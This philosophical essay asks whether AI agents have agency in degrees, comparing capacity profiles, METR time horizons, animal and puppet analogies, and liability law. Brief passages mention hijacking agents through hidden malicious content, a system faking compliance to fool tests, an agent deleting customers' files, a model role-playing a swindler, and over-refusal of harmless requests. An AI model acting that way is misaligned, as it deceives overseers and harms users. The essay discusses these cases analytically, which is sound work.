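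## Does agency come in degrees?

If a coding agent had to earn the money for its own server, it would be natural to say that it had become more of an agent, not that it had just become one. Engineers often grade autonomy by degree too. The Society of Automotive Engineers, for example, grades cars from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car never needs a driver. *Active Inference* (2026) criticizes the way such scales are now used as shorthand for agency.

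A single scale of agency has to put everything in one order. It's hard to say whether a sponge larva, which swims without anyone's instructions but can't plan, ranks above or below a coding agent, which plans well but waits for a request. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore replace the scale with an agency profile, which describes how far a system has each of several capacities.

### Three lists of capacities

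Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions, most of which have an easy and a demanding form. A system has minimal goal-directedness if it keeps seeking out certain states, restores them after a disturbance, and is easier to predict if we attribute a goal to it. In the demanding form, it compares the outcomes of its possible actions instead of repeating what has worked before. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting without a prompt, and more autonomous the more it relies on learning rather than built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Planning begins with the learned sensitivity to instrumental value that Butlin requires, and increases the further ahead the system can plan. Intentionality means acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its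 reasons and endorse or revise them.

To help regulators, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people, so the same control counts for more on a road than in a computer game. Goal complexity rises with the number of steps, subgoals and trade-offs a goal involves. Generality is the range of tasks the system can do.

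| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo plays Go superbly but affects nothing outside the game, while a Waymo car can do only one kind of job but drives among pedestrians. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile can change when developers add tools or use the model somewhere else, even if the model's weights stay the same.

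Chai and Railton's seven capacities come closer to describing how an agent works. Representation gives it a picture of its situation, and goal-directedness gives it something to aim for. Expectation uses both to estimate how good each available action would be. Decision-making selects an action, planning arranges several over time, and learning corrects wrong expectations. Autonomy is the ability to do all this more or less without outside control.

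All three lists include goals and autonomy, and none includes consciousness or self-maintenance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave out learning and acting for reasons, because they don't require an agent to have mental states like ours. Dung doesn't list generality and treats learning as part of autonomy and planning. Chai and Railton don't grade how much a system can affect. They put self-reflection, episodic memory and regulating oneself by norms in a further list of more sophisticated capacities.

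Leaving out efficacy may be an advantage. A finance minister can change far more than a shopkeeper can, but she isn't more of an agent. Regulators rightly care about efficacy and generality, but these dimensions partly measure a system's power. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, adds that a profile doesn't show what type of agency a system has, such as moral or legal agency.

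### From a sponge larva to a coding agent

Chai and Railton describe the sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner as agents with low profiles, but don't grade each of their capacities. The grades below apply their definitions to five cases, and an asterisk marks a disputable grade. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by wandering and starts up periodically to check for dust. The coding agent has fixed weights and a notes file.

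| | Sponge larva | Robot vacuum | Dog | Chat model without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Low: detects light and threats | Medium: has a map and a dust reading | High: recognises people, places and her own hunger | Medium*: encodes much about the world, but only the prompt tells it about the present | Medium*: also has files, test results and a list of its tools |
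| Goal-directedness | Low: heads for a place to settle | Low: keeps the dust down | High: wants food, company and play, and acquires new wants | Low*: tends to answer the request, but rewording can divert it | Medium*: pursues a task past obstacles, but the user sets the task |
| Expectation | None*: seems to react without comparing results | Low*: may compare routes on its map | Medium*: seems to foresee a walk when she fetches her lead | Low*: can describe likely results, but may not choose by them | Medium*: runs tests as if it expected faults |
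| Decision-making | Low: swims on or dodges | Low: starts or stops according to the dust | High: leaves her ball to chase a cat | Low*: selects words, but only in reply | High: chooses which file to open and which tool to use |
| Planning and self-monitoring | None: can't plan | Low*: may follow a planned route | Low*: can take a detour, but longer plans are doubtful | Low: can write a plan, but not carry it out | High: writes a plan, checks its progress and revises |
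| Learning | None*: its responses seem fixed | Low: learns the layout of the room | High: can remember for years what worked | Low*: takes corrections until the conversation ends | Medium*: uses results during a task and saves notes |
| Autonomy | High*: nobody directs it | Medium: starts itself, within its owner's settings | High: acts unprompted, though her owner controls the door | None: only responds to prompts | Medium: works alone once a user has given it a task |

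Some of the disputed grades depend on definitions. The larva's autonomy is high for Chai and Railton because nothing outside it controls what it does, although it has few capacities to exercise. Its autonomy is minimal under Dung's definition because it relies on inborn responses. The coding agent's medium grade for goal-directedness depends on counting an assigned task as a goal, and its grade for learning depends on counting a change in its context or notes as learning.

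Experiments could settle other grades. Dung mentions tests in which researchers make a reward less attractive. Suppose a dog has learned to press a pedal for sausage. Her trainer lets her eat sausage until she no longer wants any, then puts her back at the pedal, which now delivers nothing. If she presses less from the start, she was acting on an expectation of sausage. If she presses as eagerly as before, she was probably pressing out of habit. Engineers could test a coding agent similarly by leaving a note among the shop's files saying that the company has already replaced the faulty tax program. An agent that read the note and kept repairing the old program would deserve a lower grade for expectation.

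On these grades, the vacuum cleaner matches the chat model in six capacities and scores higher in autonomy. This result is more plausible as a claim about agency than as a measure of intelligence. The vacuum cleaner sets off by itself and changes the state of the floor, but it can't explain tax law, as the chat model can. Still, four grades are too coarse to show the difference between a map of one room and whatever a network has encoded from billions of pages of text.

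### What can be measured

The best-known measurement that bears on these profiles is METR's time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives more recent values, based on over a hundred software tasks. METR times skilled people on the tasks and, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

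*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ]

where *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* is how steeply this chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. It refers to how long people need, not to how long the model works.

In May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported a horizon of roughly 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR cautions that measurements at that level are noisy, and it considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because it needs enough tasks that a model can't do to find where the model starts to fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval from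 5 to 66 hours.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the horizon for Claude Mythos Preview falls to about 4 hours at 80 per cent success. With *h* at 16 hours, *b* is then 1. If the same curve held for easier tasks, the model would reach 95 per cent success only on tasks of up to about 50 minutes, and 99 per cent only on tasks of up to about 10 minutes. These last two figures are extrapolations, but they show how much a horizon depends on the required success rate.

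The length of task that AI systems can complete also depends on the kind of work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR itself acknowledges between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, none involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Naam calculates from companies' own data that, at 80 per cent success, AI systems manage tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's may come from how people estimate the length of a task, since METR times generally skilled programmers and a specialist could be up to ten times faster.

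The time horizon measures how long a task a system can complete, which is efficacy in the everyday sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "efficacy" to mean impact on the world, and cite the time horizon as a rough measure of goal complexity instead. On either reading, it covers only part of an agency profile. METR chooses the tasks and decides what counts as success, so the result can't show whether a system would form a goal of its own, or keep to one when nobody was scoring it. A model that gets better at programming will have a longer horizon even if nothing else about it changes, and a dog has a horizon of zero because it can't complete any of the tasks.

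Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that benchmarks like METR's conflate agency with intelligence. They propose measuring three other properties. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for help. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal after its first approach fails, including by trying a different one.

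They would train a probe for each dimension on the numbers inside the network while it works through suitable scenarios. A second kind of probe would find a direction in which to push those numbers, so that an engineer could turn persistence, say, up or down with a slider:

new numbers = old numbers + α × *v*

Here *v* is the direction and α is the size of the push. A system that faked compliance in its outputs might find this kind of test harder to fool. But Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the method still needs experimental support. Their probes, like Arghal and colleagues', might also find information that doesn't control behaviour.

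Preference rigidity is also a doubtful sign of agency. A thermostat's "preference" for 19 °C never varies, whereas people can revise the goals they were given. Rigidity is relevant to Boddy and Joseph's question of how hard a system would be to redirect. A more useful test of agency would be whether preferences stay the same when only the wording of a request changes, but shift when the system learns something that bears on them.

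### Must a thing be an agent before it can be more of one?

Most proposals for agency profiles already include a threshold for being an agent at all, which addresses the possible objection that grading a system's agency seems to presuppose that it has some. Dung says that a system without minimal goal-directedness isn't an agent, whatever else it can do. For example, a robot that picked its movements at random could start by itself and knock things over, but it would not be pursuing anything. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes a model by Bommarito and colleagues that requires a goal, perception and action for minimal agency, and treats properties such as adaptation as additions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) scores a shared baseline separately from the features that determine how far a system's agency extends.

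The thresholds differ, however. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that an entity that can't influence an environment isn't an agent. Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, remain agents although they lack efficacy. If a woman in this condition lost even her eye movements, she would no longer be an agent under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rule. Dung's threshold fits this case better, because she could still decide to count backwards from a hundred, and do it.

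Enactivists think an agent must maintain itself, so they could accept every grade in the coding agent's column and still call the system an automaton. A profile of capacities can't refute them, because it doesn't establish which capacities a thing must have to be an agent.

The comparison with having a job is also misleading in one respect. A job starts on a particular day, but goal-directedness comes in degrees, as MacDermott and colleagues' measure shows. Dung's threshold will therefore have borderline cases. Words such as "adult" have them too, and we can still apply those words confidently in clear cases.

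### Which one has more agency?

If the dimensions have no common scale, it's unclear what it means to have more agency overall. Dung proposes a rule that doesn't need a common scale: system A has more agency than system B if A is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. Applied to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades, this rule ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car above AlphaGo. It can't rank the other three of the six pairs. The Waymo car, for instance, scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

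Adding up the grades would always give an answer, but it would depend on arbitrary weights. If "none" is 0 and "high" is 3, the dog in the earlier table scores 18 and the coding agent 16. If planning counts double, they tie at 19, and if it counts triple, the coding agent leads 22 to 20. The idea of agency doesn't settle how much planning should count. The same problem can arise within a single dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same grade for efficacy to a system with limited control over physical things and one with moderate control over what people do on its advice. They say that the weighting may need to change from one use to another.

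This is a good objection to setting a legal limit on agency as a single number, but it doesn't show that agency lacks degrees. One person may have a stronger heart than another but weaker lungs, so that neither is healthier overall, yet both are healthier than they would be with pneumonia. Someone with a particular purpose can also decide how much weight to give each aspect of agency. An engineer deciding how closely to supervise a coding agent will care more about its autonomy than about how well it represents the world.

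### Is almost everything a slight agent?

If agency is measured by a list of capacities, a longer list gives a system more ways to count as an agent to some degree. Chai and Railton allow that even a motion-sensitive light switch has a minimal form of agency, because it responds to a stimulus. If responding to a stimulus is enough, mousetraps and doorbells are minimal agents too, and calling something an agent is no longer informative.

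Dung's threshold excludes some of these cases. A table doesn't seek anything, and a pocket calculator has no state that it tries to reach or maintain, so it gains nothing from being accurate. A thermostat is harder to exclude, since it restores a temperature whenever the room cools. Chai and Railton answer instead that the capacities they list depend on one another. Expectation combines representation with a goal, and learning corrects expectations, so a light switch with one fixed response doesn't have one-seventh of a dog's agency. They add that even if the larva and a grain of sand in a current moved along the same path, only the larva would be using information and energy to get somewhere.

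This answer works only if each item on the list contributes to the same kind of organisation, and some lists include items that don't. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) also has seven dimensions, but one of them, creative agency, includes the ability to publish work autonomously. A dog would get no credit for that, but it has no bearing on whether she acts when she digs up a flower bed. A better list would include only capacities whose loss would make a system worse at directing its own behaviour, and not just less clever, less powerful or less like a person. Learning passes this test, because a dog that couldn't learn would keep digging where she had never found anything.

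## Is an AI agent like a pet or a working animal?

Few people doubt that a dog is acting when she digs up a flower bed. People have also lived and worked with dogs for thousands of years, so if AI agents were like dogs, we would already know a lot about how to train them, how far to trust them and who should pay for the damage they do.

In her book *The New Breed*, Darling (2022), who studies human–robot interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for comparing robots with animals rather than people. She thinks comparing them with people confuses us about what robots can do and makes it seem inevitable that they will replace us. Animals can also sense, decide, act and learn, but in ways that differ from ours. People have used oxen to plough, pigeons to carry messages and dolphins to find underwater mines, although nobody could direct everything these animals did.

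In one of Darling's examples, Yao villagers in southern Africa look for honey with the help of a wild bird, the honeyguide. The bird can find hives but can't open them, so it leads the villagers to one. They break it open and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax and grubs. Other animals need training. During the Second World War, the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer a missile by pecking at an image of its target, though the military never used them. Darling quotes his remark that a pigeon "can be made into a machine".

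She writes that animals can feel, while robots suffer "no differently than a kitchen blender". Her book is mainly about robots with bodies, but she thinks much of it applies to AI more broadly.

The comparison fits a coding agent in some ways. Training has shaped how the agent works, and a user can leave it to do a job without knowing what steps it will take. But Darling also argues that robots should add to people's skills, as animals do, instead of replacing them. The honeyguide is useful because it does something people are bad at. A coding agent does what programmers already do, after training on programs they wrote, so the example of working animals gives programmers little reassurance about their jobs. And because Darling assumes that robots decide and act, her comparison isn't evidence that they do.

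### Johnson and Verdicchio's objections

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison in "Why robots should not be treated like animals" (2018). According to ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, a summary from Johnson's research group, they accept that robots and animals are both different from us, that people can train both and get attached to them, and that both can help or harm us. But they think the comparison misleads us about moral status, liability and how people treat one another. The legal scholar John Danaher replies to each argument in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), published on Philosophical Disquisitions.

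Johnson and Verdicchio argue that we have duties to animals because animals can suffer, and that robots can't suffer and won't in the future. If engineers one day say that a robot is suffering, they argue, this will be a metaphor. Danaher objects that this is mostly assertion. He argues that behaviour is our best evidence of what other people and animals experience, because we can't observe their experience directly. In his view, we would have the same duties to a robot that behaved like a suffering animal in every respect as we have to the animal.

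This reply is less convincing for language models, because they have been trained on many descriptions of pain and can produce more whether or not they feel any. *Why AI Doesn’t Need A ‘Mind’ To Matter* (Bariach, 2026) discusses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026. A journalist who got in by posing as an agent reported that the most successful post was about an agent's anxiety over mortality. Readers can't tell from the text of such a post whether a person or a machine wrote it, let alone whether the writer was anxious. Showing that robots can't suffer also wouldn't show that they can't act, since most of us think that companies act even though they can't suffer.

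In 2009, Schaerer and colleagues proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domestic animal is. In reply, Johnson and Verdicchio agree that somebody should be liable, but only because robots are manufactured products with some unpredictability. An owner can train an animal but didn't create it, whereas people create the whole robot, understand its circuits completely and write its software.

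Danaher answers that people have bred domestic animals for many generations, and that no one person understands everything in a robot. He also doubts that knowing how something works makes us responsible for it. Biologists have mapped the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but they aren't responsible for what worms do. Johnson and Verdicchio's claim about knowledge is especially doubtful for language models, since nobody wrote the weights by hand. But they are right that makers matter more with AI systems than with animals. The company that trained a model often runs it too, and can retrain, restrict or withdraw it at any time, while a breeder has no such control over a puppy she has sold.

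Danaher also gives the example of the neuroscientist José Delgado, who stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes he had implanted in its brain. The law could make owners fit their dogs with similar devices, but it doesn't, probably because we think this would be cruel. So the amount of control we demand from owners depends partly on the moral status of what they own. If an AI agent has no welfare, giving it an off switch isn't cruel, and we can demand more control from its operator than from a dog's owner.

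Johnson and Verdicchio's last argument concerns the idea, defended by Darling, that people who are cruel to robots may become crueller to one another. They doubt this is true even of cruelty to animals, since farmers and slaughterhouse workers don't generally become violent towards people. If it turned out to be true of robots, designers could make robots that don't look human or seem to suffer. Danaher agrees that the comparison with animals adds little here, because only evidence about robots could settle the question. The idea also has no bearing on agency, since people might get used to cruelty by practising on a doll, which isn't an agent.

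### A guide dog and an AI agent on the same errand

Suppose a blind woman wants to walk from her flat to a pharmacy. On Monday she takes her guide dog. On Tuesday she instead uses an AI agent on her phone, which receives pictures from a camera on her glasses and speaks directions into her ear.

With the guide dog, the woman has to know the way. She tells the dog to go forward or turn left, and the dog stops at kerbs and leads her around obstacles. The AI agent needs only the name of the pharmacy. It can also follow an instruction that nobody has given it before, such as to avoid the roadworks and stop at a cash machine. A border collie called Chaser learned the names of more than a thousand toys, but somebody had to teach her those names. However, understanding language also makes the AI agent vulnerable. Bariach reports warnings that attackers could hijack the behaviour of AI agents, for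 instance by hiding malicious content in what the agents read. Nobody can redirect a guide dog this way, although a stranger can distract her with food.

Even before anyone trained her, the dog wanted food, company and play, and her trainers made use of these drives. The AI agent's network started as random numbers, with no drives to use. It had tendencies by the time reinforcement learning began, but these came from earlier training on human writing. But people have partly designed the dog's drives too, by breeding guide dogs for their willingness to work.

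Reward also works differently. If a trainer gives the dog a biscuit for stopping at a kerb, the dog gets something she wanted, and biscuits will lose their appeal once she is full. In reinforcement learning, the reward only serves to adjust the network's weights, and the network need never receive it. The two do learn in somewhat similar ways. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine cells in monkeys' brains respond to rewards in a pattern that resembles the errors Q-learning corrects. But this similarity is in how behaviour changes, and it doesn't show that the network wants a high score. The dog may still get a biscuit on Monday, but the AI agent gets no reward for reaching the pharmacy on Tuesday because its training is over.

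A guide dog and an AI agent can both refuse an instruction. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey if their owner says "forward" when a car is coming. An AI agent can also tell its user to wait, and can explain why. We can check whether either is responding to the car, rather than malfunctioning, by seeing if it stops refusing once the road is clear. But the dog may also refuse because she is exhausted or frightened by fireworks. An AI agent may refuse unexpectedly too, perhaps because a harmless request resembles ones it has learned to decline, but we have no good reason to think it is protecting itself. If the software around the model blocks a payment above a fixed limit, the model itself hasn't refused.

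The dog has a welfare of her own, so a long day's work can be bad for her even if every errand succeeds. Matt Schlicht, who developed Moltbook, seems to suggest something similar about AI in a post quoted by Bariach: "Not letting your AI socialize is like not walking your dog". But a dog that stays indoors all day gets restless, while an AI agent that nobody is using performs no computation that could go badly for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents may nonetheless have a welfare, because they have desires that can be satisfied or frustrated. Even if they are right, we would have to find out what a particular system desires, and we can't learn that from what dogs enjoy.

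Finally, the developer can copy the AI agent, with everything it has learned, onto a million phones, and can restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. When a guide dog retires, her successor has to learn the work anew, and even a clone would inherit only her genes, not her training. A fault in the AI agent may therefore lead many users into traffic at around the same time, whereas a guide dog's bad habit affects only her owner.

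### Who pays when an animal does harm?

People have had rules about responsibility for harm done by animals since ancient times. In the Book of Exodus, if an ox gores someone to death, its owner goes free unless the ox was in the habit of goring and he had been warned. In that case he may be put to death.

Modern law also distinguishes between kinds of animal. In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a lion, strictly liable for the harm it does. This means that she is liable however careful she was, with a few exceptions. A dog's keeper is strictly liable only if, roughly speaking, the harm came from a dangerous trait that dogs don't normally have, or have only in particular circumstances, and the keeper knew about it. Otherwise, the victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the keeper didn't take reasonable care. American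 courts also apply strict liability to wild or otherwise dangerous animals. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* explains that the keeper has introduced a danger that people don't commonly accept from one another. Many American states also make dog owners strictly liable for bites, even if they didn't know the dog was dangerous.

None of these rules requires the animal to be an agent in law. Fourie notes that lawyers conventionally deny animals legal agency because animals can't bear duties, deliberate or pursue a claim. The rules don't depend on agency in the philosophical sense either. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) points out that strict liability applies to people who use dynamite and makers of faulty chainsaws as well as to lion tamers. A court could therefore apply similar rules to AI without first deciding whether an AI agent acts.

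The article warns against imposing strict liability for every harm that AI causes. The law on animals supports this, because it treats lions and dogs differently. But courts couldn't classify AI agents by model the way they classify animals by species, because the same model may be harmless when it summarises letters and dangerous when its scaffold lets it move money. They would have to consider what each system can do and where people use it.

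The rule about what the keeper knew could also apply to AI agents. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway* argues that existing law on negligence and defective products doesn't fit AI robots well, partly because nobody can predict or explain their behaviour. But a keeper can know that her dog bites without knowing why. Likewise, a company that knows its AI agent sometimes deletes customers' files has good reason to restrict the agent's access, even if no engineer can find the cause in the weights.

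This rule would need some changes for AI agents, however. A keeper learns little about her neighbour's dog from her own, but if one copy of an AI agent deletes files, that is evidence about every copy with similar tools. The developer may hear of such incidents long before the user does. It may also be unclear who the keeper is, because the user chooses the task while the developer controls the model. A court could hold both liable, each for what they knew and could have prevented.

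Some people have gone further and proposed making the machine itself liable. According to InsideHook, Darling compares this to the fifteenth-century practice of putting animals on trial, sometimes with their own lawyers. She mentions a 2016 proposal in a European Parliament committee to create a legal status that would have made robots liable instead of their makers. She rejects such ideas because robots, like animals, can't bear human responsibility. In *Probing Networked Agency*, Balogh (2019) questions an analogy between dogs and machines that John Sullins used in discussing whether robots can be moral agents. When a dog digs up the flower bed, we may scold her so that she won't do it again, but we don't think she has done something morally wrong, so the comparison seems to count against blaming machines.

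### Which conclusions does the comparison support?

Animals can do skilled work without a human mind and without anyone directing each step, so an AI agent's success on an errand doesn't show that it thinks as we do. The comparison also shows that we can believe AI agents act without holding them morally responsible. It shows too that people who use something unpredictable can't excuse themselves just by saying they didn't foresee what it would do.

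We can't infer from a comparison with dogs that an AI agent wants its rewards, gets bored or would be loyal to its user, because a dog's wants and attachments don't come from training alone. We also can't infer what AI agents are unable to do from what animals are unable to do. For example, AI agents can follow new instructions in plain English, which working animals can't do.

We can't use the comparison to work out whether an AI agent is an agent either, unless we first decide what makes the dog one. When the guide dog refuses to cross, she notices the car and changes what she does. If that is enough to make her refusal an action, there is a good case that the AI agent is also acting when it tells the woman to wait. But if the refusal is an action only because the dog has a life of her own to protect, the AI agent's warning is not an action, even if it also saves the woman's life.

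## Is an AI agent like a puppet?

In a puppet show, a fox steals a farmer's goose. The fox isn't an agent, because a puppeteer chooses everything it does and because it is only a character. People who call AI agents puppets may mean that someone else controls everything they do, or that the helpful assistant who seems to be speaking is a fiction.

Something can portray a character without being controlled by someone else, and vice versa. An actress playing Hamlet portrays a fictional character but moves her own arms. A surgeon controls every movement of a remotely operated surgical arm, which doesn't portray anybody.

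### Who pulls the strings?

A puppeteer chooses each of her puppet's movements as it happens and corrects it by what she sees. She bends her hand to make a glove puppet bow, and straightens her wrist if it leans too far. The "Turk", a chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770, was a puppet in this sense, because a chess player hidden in the cabinet followed the game and chose every move. A modern chess program is not a puppet, because its programmers, all of whom it can beat, made their choices before the game began.

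In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. A controller therefore needs wants and feedback about what B is doing. Dennett's example is a spacecraft that has drifted out of range. The engineers who launched it no longer control it, although light from Earth still reaches and affects it.

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to sell her bicycle for at least €150 and goes out for an hour. Meanwhile, it writes an advertisement, answers questions from three buyers, turns down €120 and accepts €160. She set the task and the lowest price, and she could have stopped the sale if she had looked at her phone. But she didn't choose what any of the messages said, and she doesn't know about the first buyer. If she had read every draft and rewritten the ones she disliked, she would have been much more like a puppeteer.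 How well the comparison fits therefore depends on how someone uses the agent as well as on how it works.

The company that trained the model isn't a puppeteer either. Nobody there is listening when a buyer asks whether the saddle is torn. A ventriloquist's dummy speaks the ventriloquist's words, but *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that if a language model's words aren't its own, it is unclear whose they are. Many of the more striking phrases in the conversations it reports did not turn up in a Google search at the time. This counts against a hidden speaker, though it doesn't prove that the words belong to the model, since a random generator also produces new phrases.

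### Does being shaped by others remove agency?

But the company did shape the system, and perhaps shaping it thoroughly enough is as bad as pulling its strings. Derk Pereboom's *Living without Free Will* (2001) contains a well-known series of four cases about this. In each, Professor Plum thinks it over and kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists use a radio-like device to make his reasoning selfish while he deliberates. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason that way. In the fourth, he grew up normally in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

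Pereboom argues that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is important enough to change this. He concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth case either, and that we don't deserve blame if our world is like Plum's.

Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but even if it is right, it concerns blame rather than agency. Pereboom set up the cases so that Plum acts on his own desires and responds to reasons. If Ms White had left town, Plum would presumably have changed his plans. He can be an agent without deserving blame, just as a dog can dig up a flower bed without doing anything morally wrong. A trained model resembles Plum in the second or third case, so its training doesn't by itself show that it can't act.

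Kristin Demetriou objected in 2010 that Plum may not be acting at all in the first case. If the neuroscientists produce each of his mental states, his own thoughts no longer lead to one another, and he does little more than display their choices. In a later version, Pereboom has them press a button once, just before Plum starts to reason, and Plum does the rest of the reasoning himself.

This suggests that we can tell shaping from puppetry by asking whether the system's present state leads to its next step or somebody else inserts that step. When the offer of €120 arrived, it went into the context alongside the instruction about €150, and the model computed a refusal from the two. Nobody inserted the refusal, although training had fixed how the model would compute it.

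Engineers could turn the same model into a puppet. They can already push the numbers inside a network in a chosen direction while it runs. A constant push that makes every reply a little friendlier is like the single press of the button. But if somebody watched each word appear and adjusted the push to get the next word she wanted, the words would be hers. The words wouldn't be the model's either if a scaffold threw away its drafts and sent buyers prewritten answers.

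Dennett argued that the past can't control us because it gets no feedback from what we do now. A developer does get feedback, since it can study records of thousands of sales and train the next version of its AI agent to haggle differently. That gives the developer real control over its products from one version to the next, though it still didn't choose what the agent wrote to a particular buyer.

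### A character in a game of make-believe

Even if nobody pulls the strings, the assistant could still be a fiction, as Hamlet is. Mallory (2023) defends a view of this kind in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. He thinks there are good arguments that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, because the chatbot has no intention to communicate. But he thinks people who chat with one are playing a game of make-believe, in which the outputs are the words of a fictional character, and so are not deluded.

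Mallory takes his account of make-believe from the philosopher Kendall Walton. When children decide the floor is lava, the carpet becomes a prop, so facts about the carpet settle what the players should imagine. A prop doesn't need a maker who intended this use. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happen to spell a story about three bears. Someone who knew nobody wrote it could still enjoy it as a story.

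The best-known early chatbot was ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that could play a therapist called DOCTOR, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory finds that implausible. If the secretary had believed the machine was an intelligent being, we would expect her to worry about switching it off at night. She was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and she wanted privacy because she was typing about her private life.

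Make-believe can also convey facts. If someone tells us that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we learn where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. Similarly, a person who tells her friends "Siri says the film is on at eight" is engaging in make-believe, but her friends still learn when the film starts. Mallory adds that the character isn't the software, since Siri has remained the same character while the software has changed.

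Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer propose something similar for machines with bodies in "Social robots as depictions of social agents" (2023). They think people understand a robot receptionist much as they understand a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. People see the raw machinery, take it as a depiction of a receptionist, and pretend to interact with that receptionist. A statue of David is similar in that we see both a block of marble and a young man with a sling, but unlike the robot, it doesn't respond to us.

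Both theories explain how sensible people can talk to machines without holding false beliefs about them. They fit Barandiaran and Almendros's observation that we often act as if an absent partner were there. But what people imagine about a thing doesn't settle what it is. A human receptionist would still be a person even if a hotel guest treated her as a character in a play.

AI agents also do much of their work without anyone pretending. For example, a buyer may really believe that she is writing to the bicycle's owner. Mallory accepts that this can happen, and would say that she is mistaken. The website also publishes the advertisement automatically, which involves no pretence. Mallory limits his claim to the chatbots that existed when he wrote and allows that later systems might have intentions of their own.

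### A role-player with tools

Mallory thinks the user is pretending, whereas Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, think the system is. They describe a dialogue system as playing a character, so that we can use words such as "knows" and "thinks" about the character without ascribing human qualities to the model. They explain apparent deception in the same way. A model whose training text ended in 2021 may name France as the football world champions, although Argentina won in 2022. It is then playing someone who is honest but out of date, though with a different prompt it might play a swindler.

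In Shanahan and colleagues' simple version, the system plays a single character. In their fuller version, it maintains many possible characters at once, and each new word rules some of them out. This would explain why the model in Shkolnikov's example could name a different secret number in each run.

An actor has a life and wants of her own offstage, but Shanahan and colleagues don't think the model does. They see it as a passive simulator, and think only the characters it produces can even appear to have goals. This makes the comparison with theatre rather strange, because there is no actor behind the characters.

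A model that has tools can do real harm even if it is only playing a part, so people who find the role-playing reassuring are mistaken. An actor playing Brutus who stabs Caesar with a real knife injures a real person. Shanahan and colleagues make the same point about a dialogue system that plays a swindler and tricks a user into sending money to a real bank account.

Real effects don't prove agency, however. A faulty trapdoor can hurt an actor too, but we wouldn't call it an agent. More importantly, some things can't be merely pretended. An actor playing a locksmith can fumble with a prop lock until it springs open on cue. But if he opens every real lock we hand him, including kinds he has never seen, he is opening locks, even if he is also playing a part. Likewise, a system that plays a skilled negotiator and gets €160 for a bicycle has negotiated a sale.

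Wanting something is different from feeling an emotion. The system could write "I'd be so sad to let it go for less" and sell the bicycle just as well without feeling sad. The role-play view is therefore most convincing when applied to emotions and claims of sincerity, and least convincing when applied to finding a way to complete a task.

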